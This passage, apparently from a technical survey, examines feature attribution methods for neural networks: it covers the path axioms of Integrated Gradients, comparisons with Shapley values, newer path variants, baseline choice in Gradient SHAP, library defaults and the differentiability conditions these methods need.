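Two features that change by the same amount do so at the same rate, so the path preserves symmetry. But if one feature changes by 1 and another by 0.5, then at t = 0.5 the first has covered half its distance and the second 84 per cent. Lerma and Lucas still saw no reason to replace the straight line, which they regarded as the simplest path that gives the desired results.

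The claim about path methods failed because it relies on a cost-sharing theorem, published by Eric Friedman in 2004, whose assumptions need not hold for neural networks. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that Friedman's cost functions never fall when demand rises and that his cost shares are never negative. A network's output can fall as a feature grows, and its features can have negative scores. Without Friedman's restrictions, a path can move a feature back and forth.

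For example, a path for f = x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1) could raise x₁, raise x₂, lower x₁, lower x₂, and then raise x₁ and x₂ again in turn. The scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which add up to 1 as completeness requires. The path also meets the other three conditions. But x₁ gets a negative score even though f never falls as x₁ rises. This cannot happen on a monotone path, where each feature moves in only one direction.

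Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input, no score may be negative. A method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy property exactly when it is an average over monotone paths. The average may be over one path or many, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both still qualify.

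To single out the straight line, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, the requirement that scores not depend on a feature's units. Suppose a model takes a temperature as input, and the temperature rises from 50 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit between baseline and input, which is 10 to 20 degrees Celsius. If we convert both values to Celsius and adjust the model to match, the predictions stay the same, so the scores should too. A path whose shape depends on the size of each change can fail this test, because it may take one route for a change of 18 and another for a change of 10.

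Their proof uses this freedom to choose units in which every feature that changes goes from 0 to 1. These features then all start at the same value and end at the same value, so symmetry requires them to move together along the diagonal. Converting back to the original units stretches the diagonal but leaves it straight. Integrated Gradients is therefore the only method based on a single monotone path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. The theorem covers networks with ReLUs wherever the integral exists.

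Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness among attribution methods in general, without assuming a path, from three other starting points:

- Proportionality, together with completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each score must be proportional to the feature's value. Sundararajan and Najmi had based an earlier uniqueness claim on this idea, with the same gap as the 2017 argument.
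- Symmetric monotonicity, together with completeness, linearity and the dummy property. If one model is never steeper in feature i than another model is in feature j, then i's score per unit of change cannot exceed j's.
- A rule for products of powers, which divides them in proportion to the exponents. For functions that equal their Taylor series, this rule extends to the whole function if the scores of the Taylor approximations converge to the scores of the function itself.

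How much this proves depends on whether one accepts the axioms. Proportionality is natural for investors who put different sums into one fund and divide the return, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for the features of a model. They doubt that any attribution method is best for every purpose, because in cost sharing no method can have all the desirable properties. The axioms also do not determine which baseline to use, and satisfying them does not guarantee that the scores are useful in practice.

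### Integrated Gradients or Shapley values

The closest rival is the Shapley value with the same baseline. Because it switches features one at a time, its paths run along the edges of the box between the two points, while Integrated Gradients cuts through the middle. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that this average satisfies all their axioms as well. The two methods agree whenever the model is a sum of products in which no feature has a power above 1. Otherwise they can differ widely:

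| Function | Input (baseline 0) | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| x₁²x₂ | (1, 3) | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | 180, 36 | 170, 46 |
| x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ | (1, 1) | 0.99, 0.01 | ½, ½ |

For the minimum, x₁ is the smaller feature at every point of the straight line, so it gets all the credit. That is reasonable if the question is what limits the output, since raising x₂ from 3 to 4 would achieve nothing. The Shapley value answers a different question, namely what the output needs. If either feature had stayed at 0 the output would have stayed at 0 too, and by that measure they are equally important. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other subjective. (Sundararajan and Najmi discuss the input (5, 1) and print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own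 formula gives ½ each.)

For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, Integrated Gradients divides the output 100 to 1, treating x₁ as a hundred factors and x₂ as one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this fair and the equal split naive. But the equal split can be defended as before, because setting either feature to zero makes the whole product zero. The cube of a sum favours Integrated Gradients more clearly. Both features affect the output only through their sum, and x₁ makes up five times as much of it as x₂, so a 5-to-1 division is hard to fault. Shapley values divide the output about 3.7 to 1.

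Integrated Gradients gives up demand monotonicity in exchange for such proportional answers. Shapley values have this property, and Sundararajan and Najmi list it among their axioms. It requires that when the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature's value should not lower its score. Take min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 3. At x₁ = 2 the output is 2, and Integrated Gradients credits all of it to x₁. At x₁ = 4 the output is 3, but the score of x₁ drops to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller feature. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 1 to 1.5. This matters when scores are used to tell people how much each of their figures helped them, because a figure can lose its credit when it improves.

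The better choice also depends on the kind of data. The straight line from black to a photograph passes only through dimmer versions of the photograph, but computing Shapley values requires the model's output on pictures in which some pixels are black and the rest keep their original brightness. These pictures may be unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this would distort the scores. Yes-or-no features favor Shapley values instead. If a feature records whether a loan applicant has a diploma, only 0 and 1 occur in the data, and Shapley values use only those. The straight line also passes through values such as 0.3 and 0.7, where training has not constrained the model's slopes.

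### Guided, blurred and reweighted paths

Most researchers who use a path other than the straight line do so because of noise rather than the axioms. A deep network's gradient can fluctuate sharply between neighbouring points, and the integral accumulates these fluctuations, which scatters high scores over irrelevant parts of the image.

Blur Integrated Gradients, which Shawn Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. It needs no black baseline, but it works only for inputs where blurring makes sense. A pixel can also brighten and then darken as the image sharpens, so the path is not monotone and non-decreasing positivity is no longer guaranteed.

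Guided Integrated Gradients, by Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues in 2021, keeps the endpoints but chooses the route step by step, each time moving the pixels with the smallest gradients. This avoids regions where the gradient is large and erratic. Because the path depends on the model, the method loses linearity, so the scores for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of their scores. It may also lose information, since some large gradients are signal rather than noise.

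Another approach keeps the straight line but weights its points unequally. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average the scores over baselines drawn at random from the line. They prove that, for uniform sampling, this is equivalent to multiplying the gradient at position α by α, so points near the original baseline contribute little. The scores then add up to f(x) minus the average output along the line, instead of f(x) − f(x′). If the gradient consists of a smooth signal plus independent noise at every point, the variance due to noise falls to a third, which they confirmed in simulations on three small functions.

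The gain is smaller than it sounds, because the scores shrink too. When the slope is constant, the scores fall by half while the typical size of the noise falls by only 42 per cent, so the noise grows relative to the scores. The weighting also brings back part of the saturation problem. In the one-ReLU example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the whole rise happens in the first half of the line, where the weights are low, and the score of x drops from 1 to 0.25.

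### Spectral Integrated Gradients

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) presents a path that adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail. For each colour channel, the method treats the difference between image and baseline as a matrix of pixel values. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, breaks each matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a size σᵢ. In natural images, the largest patterns tend to carry the main shapes, and the smallest carry texture and noise.

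The straight line scales up all the patterns at the same rate. The spectral path starts pattern i at position

sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and completes it at sᵢ + ω, where σ₁ is the size of the largest pattern and ω is a setting between 0 and 1. At ω = 1 all the patterns move together and the path is the straight line. With the value of 0.4 that Kim and colleagues use, the largest pattern enters between 0 and 0.4, one half as large between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1.

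The path does not depend on the model, so completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy property all hold. Kim and colleagues also prove a form of symmetry: if rotating an image by 90 degrees or reflecting it never changes the classifier's output, the scores rotate or reflect with the image. They conclude that the method keeps all the axiomatic guarantees of Integrated Gradients, but this goes too far. Consider an image of four pixels, with 1 and 1 in the top row, 1 and 0 in the bottom row, and a black baseline. Its largest pattern is

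| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Bottom | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The top-left pixel overshoots its final value and then returns to it. The black pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline, but it moves away from zero and back, so it can get a nonzero score. The two top pixels have equal values but take different routes, which breaks the symmetry between individual pixels. For example, if the patterns enter strictly one after the other and the model multiplies these two pixels, the left one scores 0.28 and the right one 0.72.

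In exchange, the method did well in experiments. Kim and colleagues mainly used a measure called DiffID. It adds pixels to an image in order of their scores and records the model's confidence, then removes them in the same order, and subtracts the second result from the first. Higher values are better. The new path had the best value in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, including all three on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

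| DiffID on ImageNet | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

They also retrained a classifier on small images after removing the highest-scoring pixels. With half the pixels gone, its accuracy fell to about 30 per cent, lower than for any other method they compared. Each explanation took 1.21 seconds, compared with 1.05 for Integrated Gradients. The benefit seems limited to images. In a small trial on text, the method came close to Integrated Gradients only when ω was large, which makes the path nearly straight.

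### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, leave the path alone and change how each step's credit is divided. At every step the method measures how much the output changed and shares that change among the features with the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature gives nearly everything to the features with the steepest slopes, and a high one divides the change almost equally. Myana and colleagues derive the formula by asking for the most even weights that still put a required amount on sensitive features. They prove that their bound on the part of the instability that comes from shifting weights shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.

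The weights at each step add up to 1, so the scores pass the completeness check even with far too few steps, as those of IG-Lens do. More seriously, the formula breaks the dummy axiom. A feature that the model ignores has a slope of 0, but exp(0) is 1, so the feature still gets a positive weight. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with the recommended temperature of 3, the ignored x₂ gets 42 per cent of the credit.

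Squaring the slopes also discards their signs. For f = x₁ − x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 3 and −1. The entropy method gives 1 and 1, so x₂ appears to raise the output when it lowers it. The scores therefore cannot be used to check whether a model uses a forbidden feature, or to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

To test how well the method ranks pixels, Myana and colleagues added and removed pixels in ranked order on eleven networks. The method was on average 0.44 per cent better than the next-best one on the six networks tested with ImageNet, but 0.40 per cent worse than its strongest competitor on the five tested with photographs of pets. The closest competitor was usually IDGI, an earlier method that weights directly by the squared slopes and so gives ignored features a score of zero. Agreement with object outlines improved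 by about 24 per cent, and stability under small changes to the input by a factor of about 47.

The gain in stability is the most striking of these results but the least informative. Raising the temperature makes the scores more uniform across pixels, and completely uniform scores would be extremely stable but explain nothing. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that stability and low noise do not make an explanation faithful. They chose a temperature of 3 because ranking and localization were near their best there.

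The experiments in the two 2026 papers also disagree about the older variants. On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that both the guided and the blurred path beat the straight line on all three networks in a test that adds pixels in order of score. In the same kind of test on six other networks, Myana and colleagues report that the blurred path beat the straight line on three and the guided path did so on only two. A path that gives better pictures for one network may give worse ones for another, so anyone who chooses a different path to get better pictures should compare it with the straight line on their own model.

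## Gradient SHAP: many baselines and random sampling

The axioms used to justify the straight-line path in Integrated Gradients do not determine the baseline where the path should start. Gradient SHAP uses many baselines, usually examples from the training data, and averages the resulting Integrated Gradients scores. It estimates this average by random sampling, which makes it practical to use many baselines but adds noise to the scores.

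### What a single baseline hides

A feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, so a single baseline can hide features that matter. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use a photograph of a killer whale to show this. With a black baseline, the black parts of the whale score zero, although they make up most of the animal. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

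In their more worrying medical example, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's record shows a level of 0, which would be fatal. A baseline of all zeros is meant to represent missing information, but here it contains the same fatal level, so blood sugar gets a score of 0.

With a zero baseline, the line from the baseline to the input can also pass through points unlike any input in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the zero baseline "often pathological" for this reason.

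### The usual choices

Every common baseline has some version of these problems:

| Baseline | A feature scores zero when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, or black | It is zero | Zero may have a meaning of its own |
| Average of the data | It is average | The average may never occur |
| Blurred copy of the image | It matches its surroundings | Favours edges and fine texture |
| Random noise | It happens to match the noise | Scores change from draw to draw |
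| Image as different as possible | Never | Depends closely on the image it should leave out |
| One training example | It matches that example | The choice of example is arbitrary |

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns against treating the average as a safe baseline, because in high dimensions the average state of a system is often one that never occurs. The paper applies Integrated Gradients to a model of the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution loops around two lobes. All three variables get low scores near the centre when the baseline is the average state, because the state there is close to the baseline. These low scores may reflect the choice of baseline more than the model's behaviour.

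To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues scored the pixels of 1,000 photographs with each baseline, removed the highest-scoring pixels and recorded how fast the classifier's output fell. Training examples and uniform random noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them, so the ranking depends partly on whether the test and the baseline represent a missing pixel in the same way. In another test, they removed a box around the centre of the high scores and all the baselines did about equally well, and they did not name a best baseline.

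Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define a neutral baseline by the model's output instead of by the data. They argue that the baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the output does not favor one class over another. For a two-class probability, the scores then add up to f(x) − 0.5, the difference between the predicted probability and an even split. Their algorithm searches for points on the boundary and picks one for each input. However, a point on the boundary need not represent missing information, because strong evidence for both classes can also produce an even split. Picking a separate baseline for each input also makes it hard to compare two patients' scores. The experiments used only small synthetic datasets.

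Sometimes the question determines the baseline. If a bank wants to know why this quarter's forecast differs from last quarter's, the baseline should be last quarter's input. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* points out that averaging over a wider set of baselines would instead explain why the forecast differs from the average forecast over that set. Many baselines make sense when we want to compare an input with what is typical. For example, *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a related method, cites work in particle physics that got more meaningful attributions by averaging over background events than by using a zero baseline.

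### The expected-gradients formula

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced the averaged method under the name expected gradients. Its score for feature i is

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

where E means the average over random draws of x′ from the data and of α, uniformly, from the numbers between 0 and 1. For a fixed baseline, averaging over α gives the Integrated Gradients score, and averaging over x′ as well gives the mean of those scores over all the baselines.

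Because both steps are averages, we can estimate them together:

1. Draw a baseline x′ at random from the background data.
2. Draw a position α at random on the line from x′ to x.
3. Compute the gradient of f at that point.
4. Multiply each slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Repeat, and average the results.

The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom carry over from Integrated Gradients, since averaging preserves them. Symmetry carries over only if the distribution of baselines is symmetric in the two features being compared, a condition that Sundararajan and Najmi state for averaged Shapley values, although Erion and colleagues say that it carries over like the other axioms. For example, take f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with (0, 0) and (1, 0) as equally likely baselines. The features play identical roles in f and have equal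 values, but their scores are 0.25 and 0.75, because x₁ is already at 1 in half of the baselines.

Averaging the scores from many baselines can give a different result from using the average as the baseline. Suppose a patient's risk is x², where x is the difference between their blood sugar and its normal level, and the background data contain one patient at −1 and one at 1. A patient at 0 has the lowest possible risk, but the average baseline is also 0, so blood sugar scores 0 against it. With either background patient as the baseline, the output falls from 1 to 0, so expected gradients gives a score of −1, which correctly reflects that normal blood sugar lowers the risk.

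For a linear model, the two approaches give the same result, wᵢ(xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), so a feature at its average value still scores zero. Using many baselines therefore prevents this only where the model is nonlinear.

### An example with two baselines

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 3) again, now with two equally likely baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 0). The output is 3 at the input and 0 at both baselines, so the scores must add up to 3 in each case. From (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 1, as before. From (1, 0), x₁ does not change, so it scores 0 and x₂ scores 3.

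| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Average | 1, 2 | 0.75, 2.25 |

x₁ matters twice as much as x₂ when the baseline is (0, 0), but only half as much when the baseline is the mixture. Both results are valid, but readers need to know the background data to interpret them.

The bottom row also shows that Gradient SHAP only approximates SHAP values, despite its name. Its exact scores here are 1 and 2, while the SHAP values over the same baselines are 0.75 and 2.25. More samples would not close this gap, since both pairs are exact and the difference comes from the paths the two methods use.

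Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that, with a single baseline, the two methods agree for every input and choice of baseline if and only if the function is a sum of products in which no feature has a power above 1, plus terms that each depend on only one feature. The single-feature terms can be nonlinear, so x₁x₂ + x₁² qualifies, but x₁²x₂ does not. If the methods agree for every baseline, their averages over many baselines also agree. Most neural networks do not have this form, because they apply nonlinear functions to combinations of features.

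A second condition is that the features vary independently. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that averaging Shapley values over baselines then gives SHAP values in their original, conditional form. When features are correlated, Gradient SHAP can differ widely from the conditional form, which can credit a feature that the model ignores, while Gradient SHAP always gives that feature zero.

### How noisy the samples are

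In the two-baseline example, we can write down every possible result of a single draw. If the draw picks (0, 0), the two scores are 6α² and 3α². If it picks (1, 0), they are 0 and 3. A draw of (0, 0) with α = 0.1 gives 0.06 and 0.03, and one with α = 0.9 gives 4.86 and 2.43. The correct answer is 1 and 2, and no single draw can produce it. Only the average over many draws approaches it. The typical error, measured as a standard deviation, shrinks as follows:

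| Draws | Score of x₁ (exact: 1) | Score of x₂ (exact: 2) | Sum (exact: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and reducing the error in x₁'s score to 0.01 would take 26,000. With only two baselines, sampling is a bad idea, since two Gauss–Legendre points on each of the two lines give the exact answer from four gradients. Sampling becomes worthwhile with hundreds or thousands of baselines, where evaluating even a few points on every line would take too long.

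For a fixed number of gradients, it is usually better to draw many baselines and take one random point per baseline than to draw fewer baselines and take several points for each. With 200 gradients, the typical error in x₁'s score is 0.11 if we draw 200 baselines and take one random point on each line, and 0.24 if we draw 20 baselines and take ten. Extra points on the same line reduce the error from the random choice of α, but not the error from drawing an unrepresentative set of baselines.

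*Causal Integrated Gradients* adds that one point per baseline is enough partly because the path is straight. Each feature changes at a constant rate, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which we know exactly. The paper's own method follows curved paths and must estimate this rate from neighbouring points, so it benefits from more points per baseline.

The number of draws needed for a real model depends on the model and the data. On a synthetic dataset with 60 features, Erion and colleagues found that the scores from 100 to 200 draws were close to those from 1,000. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws for photographs, and the sum of the scores still converged more slowly than with a single baseline. A simple check is to run the method again with a different random seed. If the feature ranking changes, there were too few draws to interpret it.

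### The software, and a misplaced citation

The name Gradient SHAP comes from software more than from any paper. The Python library SHAP, which accompanies Lundberg and Lee's work, offers the method as GradientExplainer, and Captum offers it as GradientShap. The R package documented in innsight's *Expected Gradients* also calls it GradSHAP. The three use very different numbers of draws by default:

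| | SHAP | Captum | innsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws per input | 200 | 5 | 50 |
| Optional noise on the input | Yes, off by default | Yes, off by default | No |
| Baselines if the user supplies none | None, user must choose | None, user must choose | All zeros |

Captum's default of five draws is too low for most purposes. In the two-baseline example, x₁ ranks above x₂ about 15 per cent of the time with five draws, although its exact score is only half that of x₂. With 200 draws this almost never happens. If innsight users supply no reference data, every line starts at zero and the method becomes a noisy version of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

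Captum's documentation describes adding noise to the input as part of the method, but the default amount is zero. This step comes from SmoothGrad, a separate technique that averages gradients over noisy copies of an input to smooth the map of scores. When noise is added, the scores explain the average output for the noisy copies, which may differ from f(x).

Captum also cites Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper as the method's source, as does Interpreto's *Gradient Shap* page, but the paper's main text does not contain the method. It presents Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs with different sets of features switched off, and several methods for particular kinds of model, including Deep SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. None of them samples gradients between a baseline and an input. The correct source is the paper by Erion and colleagues, which innsight cites.

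Captum lists two assumptions, that the features are independent and that "the explanation model is linear". Both seem to come from the 2017 paper. Lundberg and Lee's simpler version of SHAP values assumes independence. If the model is also linear, we can replace the absent features with their averages and run the model once, instead of running it many times and averaging the outputs.

The second assumption is therefore about the model f. Captum words it as a condition on the explanation, but every attribution whose scores add up has a linear explanation in this sense, so the condition rules out nothing. The two-baseline example meets both of Captum's conditions, since the features are independent (the second is 0 in both baselines) and the scores add up. Gradient SHAP still gives 1 and 2 instead of 0.75 and 2.25. SHAP's own documentation makes only the weaker claim that expected gradients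 makes Integrated Gradients values "approximate SHAP values".

The two main libraries work with models from deep-learning frameworks: GradientExplainer takes TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch models, and Captum takes PyTorch models. A support vector machine trained in another library must first be rewritten in one of these frameworks. This is a limit of the software, which relies on the framework to compute gradients. A small implementation, PlexusOne's *GradientSHAP*, instead estimates the slope for each feature numerically by running the model twice. That works for a model with ten features, where 200 draws take 4,000 runs, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 60 million.

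### Do many baselines give better scores?

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and random scores on a synthetic dataset with 60 features. Some features were in groups of three that were almost perfectly correlated, and the target was a linear function of the features plus noise. The training set had 900 examples and the test set had 100.

The benchmark has 18 measures. Each one masks features in the order of their scores and tracks the effect on the model. The measures differ in whether they keep or remove the top features, in whether they rank by positive, negative or absolute score, and in how they fill in a masked feature (with its mean, with a value from another example, or with an estimate based on the other features). Higher values are better:

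| Measure | Expected gradients | Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Remove positive, estimate | 3.525 | 3.365 | −0.020 | −0.106 |
| Keep absolute, estimate | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove absolute, estimate | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

Expected gradients scored better than Integrated Gradients on 17 of the 18 measures and worse by 0.001 on the other, the third in the table. Most of the differences were around 2 per cent, and the largest was 7 per cent. On a second dataset with independent features, expected gradients was best or tied for best on all 18.

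Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.000072 for the first result, which is the chance of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. But the 18 measures use the same data and overlap heavily, so they are far from independent, as coin tosses would be. The result supports a small, consistent advantage on these data. It provides little evidence about strongly curved networks, because the underlying relationship was linear, and for a linear model many baselines have the same effect as their average.

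Results are less favourable for photographs. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is probably because a photograph's background differs from those of nearly all training images. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then large for background pixels too, so even small or erratic slopes produce visible scores.

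Another criticism is that equal weighting treats every baseline as equally useful. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compute the scores from each baseline, then count how many top-scoring pixels they must mask to reduce the classifier's output to a set fraction. They give more weight to baselines that require masking fewer pixels.

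On seven image classifiers, the weighted average beat the equal one by 19 to 36 per cent in a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how fast the output falls. The weights were set by a rule much like this test, so an improvement was expected. The 6 to 19 per cent improvement on a separate overlap measure is better evidence. However, the equal average used only six artificial baselines: black, white, two single-colour images based on the photograph and two of random noise. The experiment therefore shows that some artificial baselines are worse than others, but does not test expected gradients with training images. Weighting also takes extra runs of the model, and the method loses linearity because the weights depend on the model.

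### One sample per training step

Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients for use during training. They wanted to add a penalty, which they call an attribution prior, to the training loss whenever a network's attributions had an undesirable pattern, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels. Integrated Gradients would need the usual 20 to 300 gradients for every example at each training step, and earlier work had found that this could make training up to 30 times slower.

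With expected gradients, they could use a single draw per example at each step. A single draw would be useless as an explanation, but training takes many thousands of small steps, and much of the noise averages out across them. Over one pass through the data, every training example can serve as a baseline. They avoided loading extra data by using the other examples in the same batch as baselines. They used one draw for images, ten for gene data and 100 for a task with only 100 patients in its training set.

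The averaging argument is not exact, because a penalty is usually a curved function of the scores. Suppose the penalty is the square of x₁'s score in the two-baseline example. The exact score is 1, so the penalty should be 1, but the average penalty from single draws is 3.6. Training with one draw therefore also penalises variation between draws, which pushes the network towards similar gradients at every sampled point. That may well be desirable, but the evidence for using one draw then comes from the experiments, not the averaging argument.

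The experiments covered three kinds of data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network trained to have smooth attributions was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one when the researchers added strong noise to the images, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93 to 85 per cent. A weaker penalty kept accuracy on clean images at 92.5 per cent but improved robustness only slightly. Penalising plain gradients also gave a small improvement in robustness. On handwritten digits, the attribution and gradient penalties performed about equally well.

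Expected gradients had a clearer advantage outside images. One network predicted how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs, and the penalty encouraged interacting genes to have similar scores. Predictions improved significantly, but they did not improve when the researchers replaced the real gene interactions with random ones or applied the same penalty to plain gradients. In another task, networks learned to predict ten-year survival from the records of only 100 patients, with a penalty that favoured using few features. Over 200 repetitions with different patients, these networks were more accurate and used fewer features than networks trained with the standard penalties or with a penalty on gradients.

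## What kind of differentiability the methods need

Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP work when the integral of the gradient along the line from baseline to input equals the change in the model's output. Models that are smooth everywhere meet this condition, and so do most ReLU networks, despite their kinks. A model whose output jumps along the line does not, even if its gradient exists at nearly every point.

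### The exact condition

Let g(α) be the output at position α on the line, as in the proof of completeness. The partial derivatives of f must exist at almost every point of the line, meaning that the exceptions have a total length of zero. Integrating them must also recover the output:

g(t) − g(0) = ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα,  for every t from 0 to 1

At t = 1 this equation is completeness. Gradient SHAP needs the same condition on the line from every baseline it may draw.

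Many papers require more than this. Kamalov and colleagues assume a differentiable model and list the method's properties for models that are "smooth along the path". *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) defines the method only for functions with continuous partial derivatives everywhere. Such smoothness is sufficient, but requiring it would exclude every network with ReLUs or max pooling (a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image).

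Sundararajan and colleagues assume a weaker condition in their proof of completeness. The output must be continuous everywhere, and its partial derivatives must be continuous except on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with zero volume in the input space. Lerma and Lucas point out that this is slightly too weak, because a continuous function can rise while its slope is zero almost everywhere, and because a path can lie entirely inside a set of measure zero.

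### The Cantor function

The Cantor function is the standard example of a function that rises without a slope. It goes from 0 to 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, and we build it in rounds. In the first round, we set it to ½ on the middle third of the interval. In the second, we set it to ¼ and ¾ on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. After ten rounds, the flat parts cover 98.3 per cent of the interval, and the function rises only on the 1,024 pieces that cover the other 1.7 per cent. In the limit, the flat parts have a total length of 1.

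*Shape Analysis, Lebesgue Integration and Absolute Continuity Connections* (2019) proves that the resulting function is continuous, has slope zero on the flat parts and has no slope anywhere else. The output rises by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, but Integrated Gradients gives the input a score of 0.

The missing property is absolute continuity. A function is absolutely continuous if its total change over any collection of separate intervals becomes as small as we like once their total length is small enough. The Cantor function is not absolutely continuous, because the pieces left after n rounds have a total length of (2/3)ⁿ but the function still rises by 1 over them. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) equivalently defines an absolutely continuous function as one that has a derivative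 almost everywhere and whose change up to each point is the integral of that derivative. The output can therefore be recovered from its slope along the line exactly when g is absolutely continuous.

An easy way to guarantee it is Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output changes by at most some constant K times the distance the input moves. Lerma and Lucas use this to repair the proof of completeness:

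1. If f is Lipschitz, then so is g, because the line has constant speed.
2. A Lipschitz function of one variable is absolutely continuous, so integrating g′ gives f(x) − f(x′).
3. Wherever f is differentiable, the chain rule splits g′ into one term per feature. If f is differentiable at almost every point of the path, integrating these terms gives the scores.

The last step requires a separate assumption that the function is differentiable at almost every point on the path. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere in the input space, but the path may lie entirely within the set of points where it is not.

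No ReLU network computes the Cantor function, because a finite network has only finitely many linear pieces on a line. The example shows that the theorem needs correcting, but it doesn't cast doubt on ordinary networks. However, a network could compute the tenth round of the function's construction, which has straight ramps on the tiny remaining pieces and is flat elsewhere. The exact score would be 1, but an estimate from gradients at 50 random points would be 0 about 42 per cent of the time, because all the points would land on flat parts.

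The methods don't need Lipschitz continuity either. The slope of √x grows without limit near 0, but its integral from 0 to 1 is 1, so an input of 1 with a baseline of 0 gets a score of 1. The estimate depends on where we take the gradients. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, PyTorch can return an infinite gradient for the square root at 0. The trapezoid rule uses the gradient at the baseline, so it would then give an infinite score, while the midpoint rule with 100 points gives 0.97.

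### Crossing a kink

When a line crosses a kink, the gradient is undefined at one point, and one point adds nothing to an integral. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, describe a small network that we can use to check this. Its loan-approval score is

f = ReLU(−1.7 · age + income + 3)

with income in thousands of dollars. Suppose a 20-year-old earning $30,000 expects to earn $50,000 at 30. Along the line between these two inputs, the number inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along. The gradient is (0, 0) before the kink and (−1.7, 1) after it. Age changes by 10 and income by 20, which gives

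age: 10 · ⅔ · (−1.7) = −11.33  and  income: 20 · ⅔ · 1 = 13.33

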